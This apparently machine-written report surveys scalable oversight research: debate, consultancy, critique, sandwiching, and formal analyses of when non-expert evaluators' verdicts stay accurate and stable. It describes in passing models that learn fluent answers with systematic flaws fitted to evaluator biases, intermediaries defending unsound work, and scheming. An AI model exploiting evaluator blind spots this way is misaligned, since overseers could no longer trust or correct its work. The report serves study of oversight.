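# The stability of evaluation in scalable oversight when evaluators lack expertise

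## Supervising work that the supervisor cannot judge

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Most of its proposals use other AI systems to explain, criticise or argue about the work for whoever must judge it. The field arose because developers train language models partly on human judgements of the models' output, and those judgements become less reliable as the output becomes harder to check.

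A hypothetical but ordinary case shows the difficulty. A city's transport manager, who is not an engineer, wants to run heavier electric buses over a bridge from the 1960s. An AI model has written a forty-page structural assessment concluding that the bridge can carry them. A second model explains the assessment to her by defining the terms, summarising the calculations and answering her questions promptly and in good prose. She must accept the assessment or send it back by Friday.

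She is the evaluator, the person (or, in many experiments, the weaker model) who must give a verdict on an AI system's work. The second model is an intermediary. By Thursday she will probably feel that she understands the bridge much better than she did on Monday. But she may be no better at telling a sound assessment from an unsound one, because an explanation of an unsound assessment might read just as well. The explanation also doesn't let her inspect the reasoning behind the assessment. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

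### From verdicts to training signals

The manager's verdict affects more than one bridge if a developer trains a model on it. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. A separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the original model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely, so it learns to produce whatever the raters reliably prefer.

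*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal can come from. In Go, a program can supply the signal because the rules determine who has won. Image labelling needs a human signal, because people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for it. In other tasks, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge what an AI system did. Economic policy could be judged by growth some years later, but learning this way would be very slow.

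Human feedback fails on such tasks because raters share blind spots. Suppose raters compare pairs of engineering assessments, one sound and one unsound, and choose the better written one seven times in ten, whichever is sound. If good writing is no more common among the sound assessments, the reward model learns nothing about soundness and a good deal about fluency, meaning how clear, confident and well formed a text is. Collecting ten times as many ratings only makes the reward model fit this preference more precisely, because random slips largely cancel out over many comparisons but a shared blind spot does not. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but contain systematic flaws fitted to human biases. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because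 training rewards such answers.

### Two meanings of one term

The term "scalable oversight" has two meanings, both presented in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using limited amounts of human oversight effectively in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the supervision of systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The later definition adds the possibility that human judgement is not just scarce but too poor for the task, however much of it is available. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable oversight" can also mean extending oversight to a large number of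 inputs.

The transport manager's problem is of the 2022 kind, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. The overseer need not be human. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to a "human (or otherwise weak) evaluator", and researchers often use a weaker model as a cheap stand-in for a person. Most of this remains laboratory work. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

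### What the evaluator sees and decides

A protocol is a fixed set of rules by which evaluator and intermediaries interact before a verdict. Six of them recur in the literature.

In critique, the evaluator sees an answer along with a model's list of possible faults in it. She decides which faults are real, then judges how good the answer is. The method assumes, as Saunders and colleagues state explicitly, that judging the critique is easier than judging the answer. For example, once someone has pointed to the line, confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it would have been.

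In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and responds to the evaluator's questions. After a fixed number of rounds, the evaluator picks an answer. The experimenters assign the adviser its answer, which is wrong in half the cases. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain that this simulates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

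In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would itself choose rather than one assigned to it. The evaluator still sees the same kind of conversation and makes the same kind of decision. This protocol is the closest to everyday chatbot use, and to the manager's week with her second model. The two forms of consultancy give very different results for an evaluator who accepts the model's answer without checking it. By design, she will be right exactly half the time in consultancy, but in open consultancy she will be right as often as the adviser is. With a strong adviser, she may therefore score very highly in open consultancy without evaluating anything.

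In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and the evaluator reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because the answers conflict, she cannot defer to both systems. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that each side would expose the other's errors, and a theorem about idealised debaters gives some support for this. Kenton and colleagues also study open debate, a variant in which one debater chooses its side and the other must oppose it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the opponent is a critic, closer to a verifier than an advocate, and the consultant used for comparison never has to argue for an answer it would not give.

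Task decomposition, which its inventors call amplification, changes the evaluator's job more than the others do. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for a team made up of a person H and several copies of the current model X. To answer a question Q, the person asks the model a series of subquestions, reading each subanswer before asking the next, and then writes an answer. The model is then trained to give that answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder question. The evaluator chooses the subquestions and combines the subanswers, and never has to judge a finished forty-page assessment all at once.

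When a weaker model supervises a stronger one, it sees the task and labels answers as best it can, with no intermediary. The stronger model then trains on those labels, including the errors. The approach takes its name from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Confirmation bias* (2025) asks whether the strong model can end up more capable than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Because nothing improves the labels before training, any improvement on them has to come from the training itself.

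These descriptions simplify the proposals. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, complain that important technical details often go unspecified. Two experiments called "debate" may differ in who picks the sides, who may ask questions and what the judge may read.

### Sandwiching

These protocols cannot be tested on work that nobody can judge, because nobody could tell whether the verdicts were good. Researchers therefore usually test them on tasks that some people can judge, but leave those people out of the protocol.

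Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called this design sandwiching. The model sits between people who know less about the task than it does and experts who know more. The less knowledgeable group must reproduce the experts' judgements with the model's help but without the experts'. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code must get a model to write programs as well as it could if software engineers had trained it. In another, people fluent in only one language must do the same for translation between English and French. She focuses on what she calls fuzzy tasks, for which no simple program could supply an adequate training signal.

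Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, making as many attempts as they like, until they are convinced that they have succeeded. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the outcome only after the non-experts have finished. If the protocol failed, the researchers revise it and repeat the cycle. The goal is a protocol that works the first time without expert correction, because no expert will be able to correct people who supervise a system that outperforms every expert. A hint from an expert during the test would spoil it, since the non-experts might then succeed with help that will not be available with such a system. Simpler versions replace the experts with a question set that has a known answer key.

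The design therefore needs a reference better than the model. Without one, when the assisted manager rejects an assessment that the engineers accept, no one can tell who is wrong. Yet scalable oversight is meant for systems for which no such reference remains. In an appendix to her essay, Cotra starts from the assumption that techniques that worked while experts surpassed the model have a good chance of continuing to work once they no longer do. That may be so, but a sandwiching experiment cannot show it. As models improve, it also becomes harder to find tasks on which experts still outperform them.

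Experiments can also differ in why their evaluators lack expertise. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that an easy way to produce non-experts is to take people who could do the task and give them too little time or hide some relevant facts. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the judge is not allowed to see an article that the debaters have read. In others, the judge has the same information as the debaters but is a weaker model. A protocol that makes up for missing information need not make up for weaker ability, or the reverse.

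### What an evaluator may lack

The transport manager lacks at least five things, and they differ in whether a text can give them to her.

Subject knowledge is the most obvious thing the supervisor lacks. She does not know what fatigue cracking is or how load spreads across a bridge deck. An intermediary can tell her, and if what it tells her is true, she will know it, at least for a short time.

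Expertise is what it takes to tell good work from bad in a field without help, and it combines subject knowledge with practised judgement. An engineer with twenty years' experience of bridges might use that judgement to find the corrosion figure on page 19 too low for a river crossing of that age, before she could say why. An intermediary can point out the figure, but the manager has not seen enough cases to judge whether it deserves attention.

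She may also lack institutional information, which an organisation or profession knows but has not put in its public texts. Perhaps a contractor replaced two bearings in 1994 and nobody updated the drawings, or the city once turned down a similar request for reasons that only a deputy engineer remembers, and that engineer is also the only person allowed to approve a change. A text can convey all of this, but someone has to write it and the intermediary has to receive it. Sometimes the non-expert is the one who has such information. A commenter on Cotra's essay compares sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows what the contract is for, so the true expert would be an owner who is also a lawyer. The commenter does not think that centuries of such dealings have produced a good solution.

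Sometimes a supervisor lacks only time. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who must confirm that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Comparing two entries is easy and requires no expertise, but there are too many entries to compare. A summary saves time if its writer left out the right things, but a supervisor cannot check that without reading the full document.

The last item is a standard, which makes a verdict right or wrong independently of the verdict itself. Whether the bridge will stand under a given load has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether it is safe enough depends on how much risk the city will accept for how much money, and perhaps no one has settled that. Zhang and colleagues restrict their analysis to statements with a definite truth value. Christiano and colleagues grant that amplification has no external measure of a good answer, and that the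 measure is implicit in how the person combines the pieces, which usually involves both facts and value judgements. An intermediary can propose a standard, but the city does not have one until somebody with the authority to adopt it does so.

A text can give an evaluator facts, including an organisation's unwritten ones once someone has written them down. It can also save her reading time, but she then has to trust whoever selected the material. It is much less clear that a text can give her practised judgement, and it cannot settle a standard that nobody has chosen. For every protocol, we therefore need to ask whether an intermediary can supply what the particular evaluator lacks, and whether the verdicts she reaches through it still measure the soundness of the assessment or instead measure how well the second model explains.

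## What makes evaluation a well-defined and stable operation

A single verdict from the transport manager is not enough to tell whether she judged the engineering or the second model's prose. That takes many verdicts and something to compare them with.

### Four inputs and three failures

An evaluator e judges a piece of work w, given m, an intermediary's account of the work. Her verdict, v = J(w, m, e), depends on all three and equals 1 if she accepts the work and 0 if she rejects it. The standard does not depend on who judges the work or with what help, so it is a function of w alone, s(w), which equals 1 if the work is right and 0 if it is wrong. A verdict is correct when J(w, m, e) = s(w).

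*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a model judge in much the same way, as a function from the thing judged and a supplied context to a verdict. The definition includes no standard of correctness, so a judge can satisfy it and return a verdict on any question, even one that has no correct answer.

Evaluation can fail in three ways. Verdicts are inaccurate if they often differ from s(w). They are unstable if their relation to s(w) changes when, for example, only the wording of m or only the choice of intermediary changes. They lack a standard if nothing determines s for the question, in which case the evaluators may all agree and still be neither right nor wrong.

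Inaccuracy and instability are separate faults. An engineer who rejects one in ten sound assessments, no matter who explains them to him, is somewhat inaccurate but stable. A manager who was right all year because her intermediary happened to be honest may become inaccurate when the city changes supplier.

These are working definitions, and the literature has no agreed ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an eye on AI* that notions of human oversight lack a common foundation. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proposes a formal definition for predictive models, in which an evaluator sees a sample of examples and must estimate how well a model does on the population they come from. If a strong evaluator reports that the model is accurate, this holds for any population, whereas the same report from a weak evaluator means that either the model is accurate or an assumption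 about the population is false. Most evidence about assisted evaluators is closer to the weak kind, because it applies to future work only if that work resembles the test questions.

### When judging does worse than deferring

Two rates describe how an evaluator's verdicts relate to the standard: p, the share of right answers she accepts, and q, the share of wrong answers she rejects. An evaluator with p = 90% and q = 40% accepts most answers, right or wrong, but catches some errors. The table shows the results when she judges a thousand answers from a model that is right 75% of the time and a thousand from one that is right 95% of the time.

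| Out of 1,000 answers | Model right 75% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 675 | 855 |
| Right answers rejected | 75 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 100 | 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 775 | 875 |
| Correct verdicts if she accepts everything | 750 | 950 |

When the evaluator judges the weaker model's answers herself, her verdicts are 77.5% accurate, slightly better than the 75% she would get by deferring to the model. With the stronger model, her accuracy rises to 87.5%, but deferring would give 95%. She would therefore do better to defer to the stronger model, even though her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hasn't changed.

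If the model is right with probability b, her verdicts are correct with probability pb + q(1 − b), and deference is correct with probability b. Setting these equal gives the break-even point, b = q / (1 − p + q), which here is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. The comparison depends entirely on her rejections, because her verdicts match deference whenever she accepts an answer. When the model is right 80% of the time, she rejects 80 right answers and 80 wrong ones in every thousand, and when the model is any better, most of the answers she rejects are right.

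She can raise the break-even point by becoming more lenient, but this helps only to a limited extent. Suppose her impressions of how sound right and wrong answers are follow normal distributions of equal spread, the usual textbook assumption, and she accepts any answer above a threshold. If she lowers the threshold until she accepts 97.5% of right answers, she will also accept about 82% of wrong ones. This raises the break-even point to about 88% and her accuracy with the 95% model to about 93.5%, still below the 95% she would get by deferring. Lowering the threshold further only brings her closer to accepting everything.

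Her verdicts are still informative. She accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so her acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. For the model that is right 95% of the time, this raises the odds from 19:1 to 28.5:1. Her rejection multiplies the original odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, lowering them to 4.75:1. A rejected answer is still probably right, but much more doubtful than before.

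Whether that helps depends on how the city uses her verdict. If her rejection is final, it does harm on average, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If her rejection sends the assessment to an engineer, it is useful, because her 115 rejections include 20 of the model's 50 errors, while 115 answers picked at random would include about six. Even a final rejection could be worth making if an unsound bridge is far worse than a delayed bus route, although she rejects 4.75 correct answers for each error she catches.

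Fluency can destroy this information without much effect on her accuracy. Suppose the wrong answers become so fluent that she accepts 90% of them, as she does the right ones. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so her verdict doesn't change the odds. With the 95% model, she is still correct 86% of the time, compared with 87.5% before, so anyone who looked only at her accuracy would hardly notice that she had stopped evaluating. Her original 60% acceptance rate for wrong answers might itself be an average of 30% for plain ones and 90% for an equal number of fluent ones. Any change in the mix would then change q, making her verdicts unstable as well as inaccurate.

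### Standards that somebody has to choose

Every figure in the example depends on a prior division of the answers into right and wrong. The overseers in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) had no such division. For three months, the researchers followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students did exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five logs a week of the students' conversations with the assistant and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved.

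All eight tutors had the expertise to teach the course, but their verdicts still conflicted. One noticed that he or she had criticised something in one conversation and then taken the opposite view in another. Another found it very hard to strike the right balance. By the second workshop, after twelve weeks, several were asking for a shared goal, and one expected a clear goal to make the work fairer.

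Faas and colleagues argue that better information would not have solved this. Measuring how well an overseer detects errors requires counting the errors she catches and her false alarms, which is possible only with a standard for what counts as an error. They take this point from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which treats oversight as a signal detection task, where an observer must tell a signal from noise. Mathematics determines whether a formula in a statistics exercise is wrong, but no fact settles how much of the solution a hint may give away. Someone has to choose a rule before a tutor can be right or wrong about whether a hint breaks it.

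An evaluator's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of rule. In a hypothetical example, a tutor reads ten replies and rejects the four that give away the last step of an exercise. If the rule is that students must take the last step alone, the tutor has caught every error and raised no false alarms. But if the rule is that no student should end up stuck, and two of the six accepted replies left a student stuck, the tutor has missed both errors and raised four false alarms.

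Averaging the tutors' opinions doesn't avoid the choice either, because deciding whose opinions count, and how much, is itself a value judgement. According to Faas and colleagues, an interface can display a standard, show tutors where they differ, and give them a place to argue about it. Someone still has to choose the standard, and if nobody has that job, the choice falls to whichever tutor happens to open the conversation. The researchers made such a choice in week nine of the study, when they turned recurring themes in the feedback into new instructions telling the assistant to explain context briefly and give less revealing hints.

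Eight tutors on one course cannot show how common the problem is, but the argument depends on whether the judgement is about values, not on the number of tutors. Disagreement among experts is poor evidence that a judgement is about values. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may well disagree about this, although current oversight protocols assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Whether the other model is scheming is a matter of fact, so more evidence could in principle settle that dispute, whereas it could not settle one about how much a hint should reveal.

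### When the evaluator is wrong about what she is judging

An evaluator with a settled standard may still give misleading verdicts if she has false beliefs about what the AI system did. In a 2017 example, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such approval as approval of what the evaluator believed she saw. A developer who knows she believed the hand had grasped the ball can conclude that she values grasping and reward that instead.

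Their theory describes each piece of work by its features, the properties the evaluator cares about. In the simplest case, where she sees the whole work, it has these parts:

- λ(w) lists how strongly each feature is really present in the work w.
- ε(w) lists how strongly she believes each feature to be present.
- R lists the weight she gives each feature, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't.
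- G(w), the true worth of the work by her own values, is the sum of the real strengths multiplied by their weights, ⟨λ(w), R⟩.
- F(w), the score she actually gives, is the same sum with the believed strengths, ⟨ε(w), R⟩.

A human belief model consists of the features, λ, ε, and the set of weights that are initially possible. Lang and Forré first assume that the developer knows this model and the evaluator's scores, but not R, and ask whether the scores determine G. If adding some list of weights R′ to R would leave every score unchanged, the developer cannot use the scores to tell R from R + R′. If the change would also alter the true worth of some possible work, the developer cannot know that worth. Lang and Forré call the set of all such undetectable differences in G the ambiguity, and the belief model is complete if the ambiguity is zero. This is guaranteed if, for example, the true feature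 list of every possible work is a weighted sum of the lists the evaluator believes for the works she has seen.

In one of their examples, an evaluator judges programs by four features, and these are her beliefs about the programs she has seen:

| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
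| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Program D contains a security vulnerability that she has missed. She thinks none of the four programs is vulnerable, so her scores would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A developer who tried to infer her values from these scores could end up with a model that writes vulnerabilities on purpose and still fits all her feedback.

Now add a fifth program, E, which she believes to be valid and vulnerable and which has neither of the other features. Suppose she gives D a score of 1 and E a score of −4. She believes the two differ only in the vulnerability, so its weight must be −5. The developer can then work out that D is worth 1 − 5 = −4 by her own values, even though she still hasn't noticed its vulnerability. The developer needed only one program in which she noticed a vulnerability to correct her score for D.

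The correction works only because the developer knows that D has a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. Someone who knows that much about the code has most of the expertise she lacks. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement with belief model covering. One belief model covers a second if, for every list of weights in the second, the first has a list that yields the same true worth for every work and the same score for everything the evaluator sees. If the covering model is also complete, her scores determine G even though nobody knows the true model. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. A developer could list a thousand candidate features in the hope of including combinations that match the evaluator's four. But if all thousand vary independently, and he knows nothing else about her values, he needs her scores on at least a thousand works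 to remove the ambiguity.

They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs. They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiment on it. The theory also assumes that R is fixed, so it does not help with a tutor whose view of hints changes from one conversation to the next.

In assisted evaluation, ε is the important quantity because it is what an intermediary changes. If the intermediary points out the vulnerability in D, the evaluator's belief about D becomes correct and the ambiguity disappears without a fifth program. If the intermediary explains away the vulnerability in E, the ambiguity returns. A belief model fitted with one intermediary may therefore be wrong for the next.

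### Testing for stability

If p and q describe how verdicts relate to the standard, a stability test should check whether p and q stay the same when something changes that ought not to matter. Accuracy is the wrong quantity to track because it can change while p and q stay fixed. In the worked example, the evaluator's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.5% only because the model improved. Stability is also not enough by itself, since an evaluator who accepts everything is perfectly stable.

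Like sandwiching, a stability test needs reference verdicts, and their reliability depends on who or what produced them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the test suite's 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement between judge and reference is therefore agreement with another model, which the paper acknowledges as a real weakness. If both models mistake the same kind of fluent error for correct work, that shared mistake will raise their agreement.

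The test also needs enough wrong answers. A thousand answers from a model that is right 95% of the time contain about 50 errors, and an estimate of q from 50 errors has a margin of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 370 errors, or about 7,400 answers. Experimenters can save labour by planting errors, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a strong model makes.

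The experimenter can test the effect of wording by writing each item, right or wrong, in a plain and a polished version and sending the two versions to different evaluators. If evaluators accept 30% of the wrong items in plain form but 90% in polished form, their verdicts measure polish to that extent. Model judges need the same test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order among their known errors, and notes that many evaluation pipelines still treat their outputs as ground truth. It also warns that overall results can become biased or unstable when a judge does better on some parts of the test than on others.

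Swapping the intermediary means having several models explain the same items, with at least one instructed to defend the unsound ones. If verdicts follow the recommendation regardless of the work's quality, the evaluator is deferring. Evaluators should hold the same beliefs about each model, because *Confirmation bias* identifies beliefs about the system as a separate source of bias. A harsher version trains the intermediary to get work accepted, since training can find wordings that no experimenter thought of.

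The remaining change is to use harder items. Reporting p and q separately for each level of difficulty shows where the evaluator can no longer tell right from wrong. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats this as a limit of resolution. Each evaluator can distinguish some cases but not others, and oversight that depends on distinctions she cannot draw fails however small the gap in ability between her and the AI system. If a sound assessment and an unsound one look identical to the transport manager, she will treat them alike, no matter how hard she tries. An intermediary helps only if it reports differently on the two assessments because one of them is unsound.

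A fall in q on harder items can also have more ordinary causes than a lack of expertise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention among the reasons overseers miss cues they need. Repeating the test with twice the time would help to identify the cause. If q recovers, the evaluator was short of time, and if not, she may lack expertise.

### How few expert labels a model judge can save

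All these tests use expert labels, which are slow and expensive to produce. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that using a strong model as a judge to supply most of the labels saves little expert labeling when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, which is the case that matters most for oversight.

In their setting, a developer wants to know how often a new model is right. He has a few answers with expert labels and many more that only a cheap judge has labelled. The judge's labels are biased, but he can use the experts' labels to estimate the bias. Suppose the judge accepts 88.5% of ten thousand answers. On 200 further answers that both judge and experts have labelled, the judge's acceptance rate is 6.5 points lower than the experts'. The developer adds 6.5 points to the 88.5% and estimates that the model is right 95%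 of the time. This estimate has no systematic error, but its precision depends largely on the 200 answers from which he calculated the correction.

How much the judge's labels help depends on ρ, their correlation with the experts' labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the effective number of expert labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model being evaluated is right. In that case, even unlimited labels from the judge can at most double the effective number of expert labels, so a developer who needed a thousand expert labels would still need at least five hundred.

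Their condition is the same break-even point, because the judge's agreement with the experts is the accuracy of its verdicts, and how often the model is right is the accuracy of deferring to it. The limit therefore applies whenever judging is no more accurate than deferring. For the evaluator in the worked example, that means any model that is right at least 80% of the time. Her verdicts save much less than half of the expert labels. With the 95% model, ρ² is about 0.04, so a thousand expert labels would be worth about 1,044 however many verdicts she gave.

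The limit can apply even to a judge that catches every error. Suppose a model gets one answer in a hundred wrong, and the judge rejects all of these wrong answers but also an equal number of right ones. The judge is correct 99% of the time, the same as the model, but half of its rejections are mistaken, and only an expert can tell which ones. By the formula, adding its labels to the experts' would be equivalent to having about 1.98 times as many expert labels.

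Dorner and colleagues show that for any rate of agreement with experts from 50% up to just under 100%, a judge's labels can be unbiased on average and still carry no information. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with the experts on 90.5% of the answers by chance alone.

A judge that agrees well with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 84 right and 6 more, for a true score of 90. Model Y gets the same 84 right and 10 more, for a true score of 94. If a developer uses the judge's answers as the answer key, X scores 94, because it agrees with the judge on the 84 and also on the 10 questions that both get wrong. Y shares only 6 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal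 always happens with yes-or-no questions when both models correctly answer every question the judge does.

They also calculated the possible savings on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of chatbot answers, with models from 2023 and 2024. The savings factor was almost always below two, and often well below, except when strong models judged much weaker ones. Those models are long out of date, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges. It also applies to human judges, including crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they rate.

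The limit assumes that the developer draws test items uniformly at random, and other sampling methods might do somewhat better. More importantly, the limit loosens as the judge becomes more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many can reduce it by a factor of up to twenty. Such a judge is possible even for the strongest models if the task is much easier to check than to do.

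## Whether judging work takes the expertise needed to do it

No explanation will make the transport manager a competent judge of a structural assessment by Friday if judging one takes all the expertise needed to write one. But if judging takes much less, a good intermediary might supply the expertise the manager lacks.

### The case that checking is easier

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other safety researchers, Leike (2023) states the hopeful view as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His main example is the bug report that is also used to motivate critique. If a second model names a suspect line in a large code base and an input that should make it fail, a programmer can run the code on that input and check whether it fails, even if she could not have written the program.

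Leike compares judging work to checking answers to problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. Finding a factor by hand takes a lot of trial division, but anyone who is given 89 can confirm it with a single division, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. Leike finds the same pattern in sport, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play, and in shops, where people choose smartphones they could not build.

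The analogy also implies that there may be no short proof that a program has no bugs, just as there may be none for a "no" answer to an NP problem. An evaluator who accepts a program because she has dismissed every reported bug relies on the critic to have found any real ones. Leike acknowledges that the evaluator may not find all the problems in a code base.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty and the critic reports a real bug in 140 of them. The evaluator confirms every real bug and dismisses every imaginary one, so p is 100% and q is 70%. By the break-even formula, she now does better than deference for any model that makes mistakes. She accepts 860 programs, of which 60 are faulty, so the faulty share falls from 20% to 7%. But the 70% depends on the critic. If the critic reported real bugs in only 20 of the faulty programs, she would accept the other 180, and her own work would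 feel the same to her.

Some work is harder to judge than to do. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature. The principle that evaluation is easier than doing the work therefore needs testing in each field. Leike expects it to hold for academic research, including research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but he is unsure whether anyone can evaluate economic policy well. He suggests an experiment in which researchers add a subtle flaw to a real answer and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random, with or without an assistant. Someone in his audience objected that evaluators might learn to spot the tampering instead of the flaw.

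The history of science also supports the hopeful view. Scientists have repeatedly established truths that nobody knew or could verify beforehand, because they had outcome signals, such as whether an idea predicted an observation or solved a practical problem. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an undiscovered planet should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place, without having to redo the calculation. Developers can train a model on these signals whenever its answers have consequences that somebody can observe.

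However, outcomes are useful only if they arrive in time. A bridge may carry an unsafe load for twenty years, and philosophers get almost no outcome signals. Where such signals are missing, scientists rely on each other's judgement. The replication crisis, in which repeated experiments failed to reproduce many published findings, suggests that researchers can learn to satisfy reviewers without being right. The successes also come from communities of experts, many of whom worked in good faith for decades, and a single outsider with a deadline is in a very different position.

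### The client who doesn't know what she is buying

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

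Wentworth thinks that something similar happens by default when people buy mental work they could not do themselves. They misread what the expert tells them. They also struggle to choose an expert, because telling one from a charlatan takes some of the same expertise. Worst of all, they often don't notice that anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to try again and no idea what to change. For AI, the choice is which behaviour to train, and raters cannot reliably reward expert work if they cannot recognise it.

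Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, and trusts the answer. Neither the boss nor the colleague notices that the model didn't assess the plan. The example dates from the time of GPT-3, and Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler.

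There is independent evidence that people fail to notice when they haven't understood something. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper about generative AI in university mathematics, cites research that found only a weak correlation between how well students think they understand technical material and how well they actually do. The manager's feeling on Thursday that she now understands the bridge is therefore poor evidence that she does.

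Wentworth says better interfaces would prevent some mistakes, but designing them takes enough expertise in the subject to know which mistakes to expect. He advises clients to learn the subject themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to help.

### Bounties, professions and an uncle's app

In the comments on the essay, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument proves too much, because most office work is delegated and the chief executive of Boeing could not design a modern plane. Wentworth answered that when such delegation succeeds, there is usually another explanation. The buyer may have been able to do the work, may only need to look good to other non-experts, or may want something standardised, such as a simple will. In standardised professions, he said, experts can tell to some extent when other experts are making mistakes. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example,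 but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. He guessed that Boeing's planes are far from the best possible.

Making that guess means accepting much of the hopeful view, because an overseer has to keep unsafe planes out of the air, and a mediocre plane that flies safely meets that standard. The point about professions is harder to answer. Passengers can trust a plane they don't understand because engineers and regulators do understand it, but scalable oversight is for work that no such group can judge unaided.

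A commenter called DirectedEvolution proposed that non-experts offer bounties. President Kennedy, for example, could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, and he could have told whether one had succeeded without knowing any rocket science. On this account, a non-expert can buy any result that experts can achieve, provided she can recognise it and make a credible offer for it. Louis XV had plenty of money but could not buy a smallpox vaccine, because his contemporaries had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

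Wentworth accepted most of this, but he rejected the idea that a client who cannot recognise good results could also pay someone to find a way of recognising them. She would then have to judge the proposed methods, and she is no better able to judge those than the results.

Simon Fischer offered ordinary software as a counterexample, since a client can click through an app to see whether it works. Wentworth replied with the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for an app to track his customers. The uncle noticed that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell a competent developer from an incompetent one without paying each to build the whole app. Fischer thought this was a practical problem that did not support such a general claim. He seems right about slowness, which any user can see. His reply does not apply to a flaw that lets strangers read the customer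 list, because ordinary use of the app would never reveal it.

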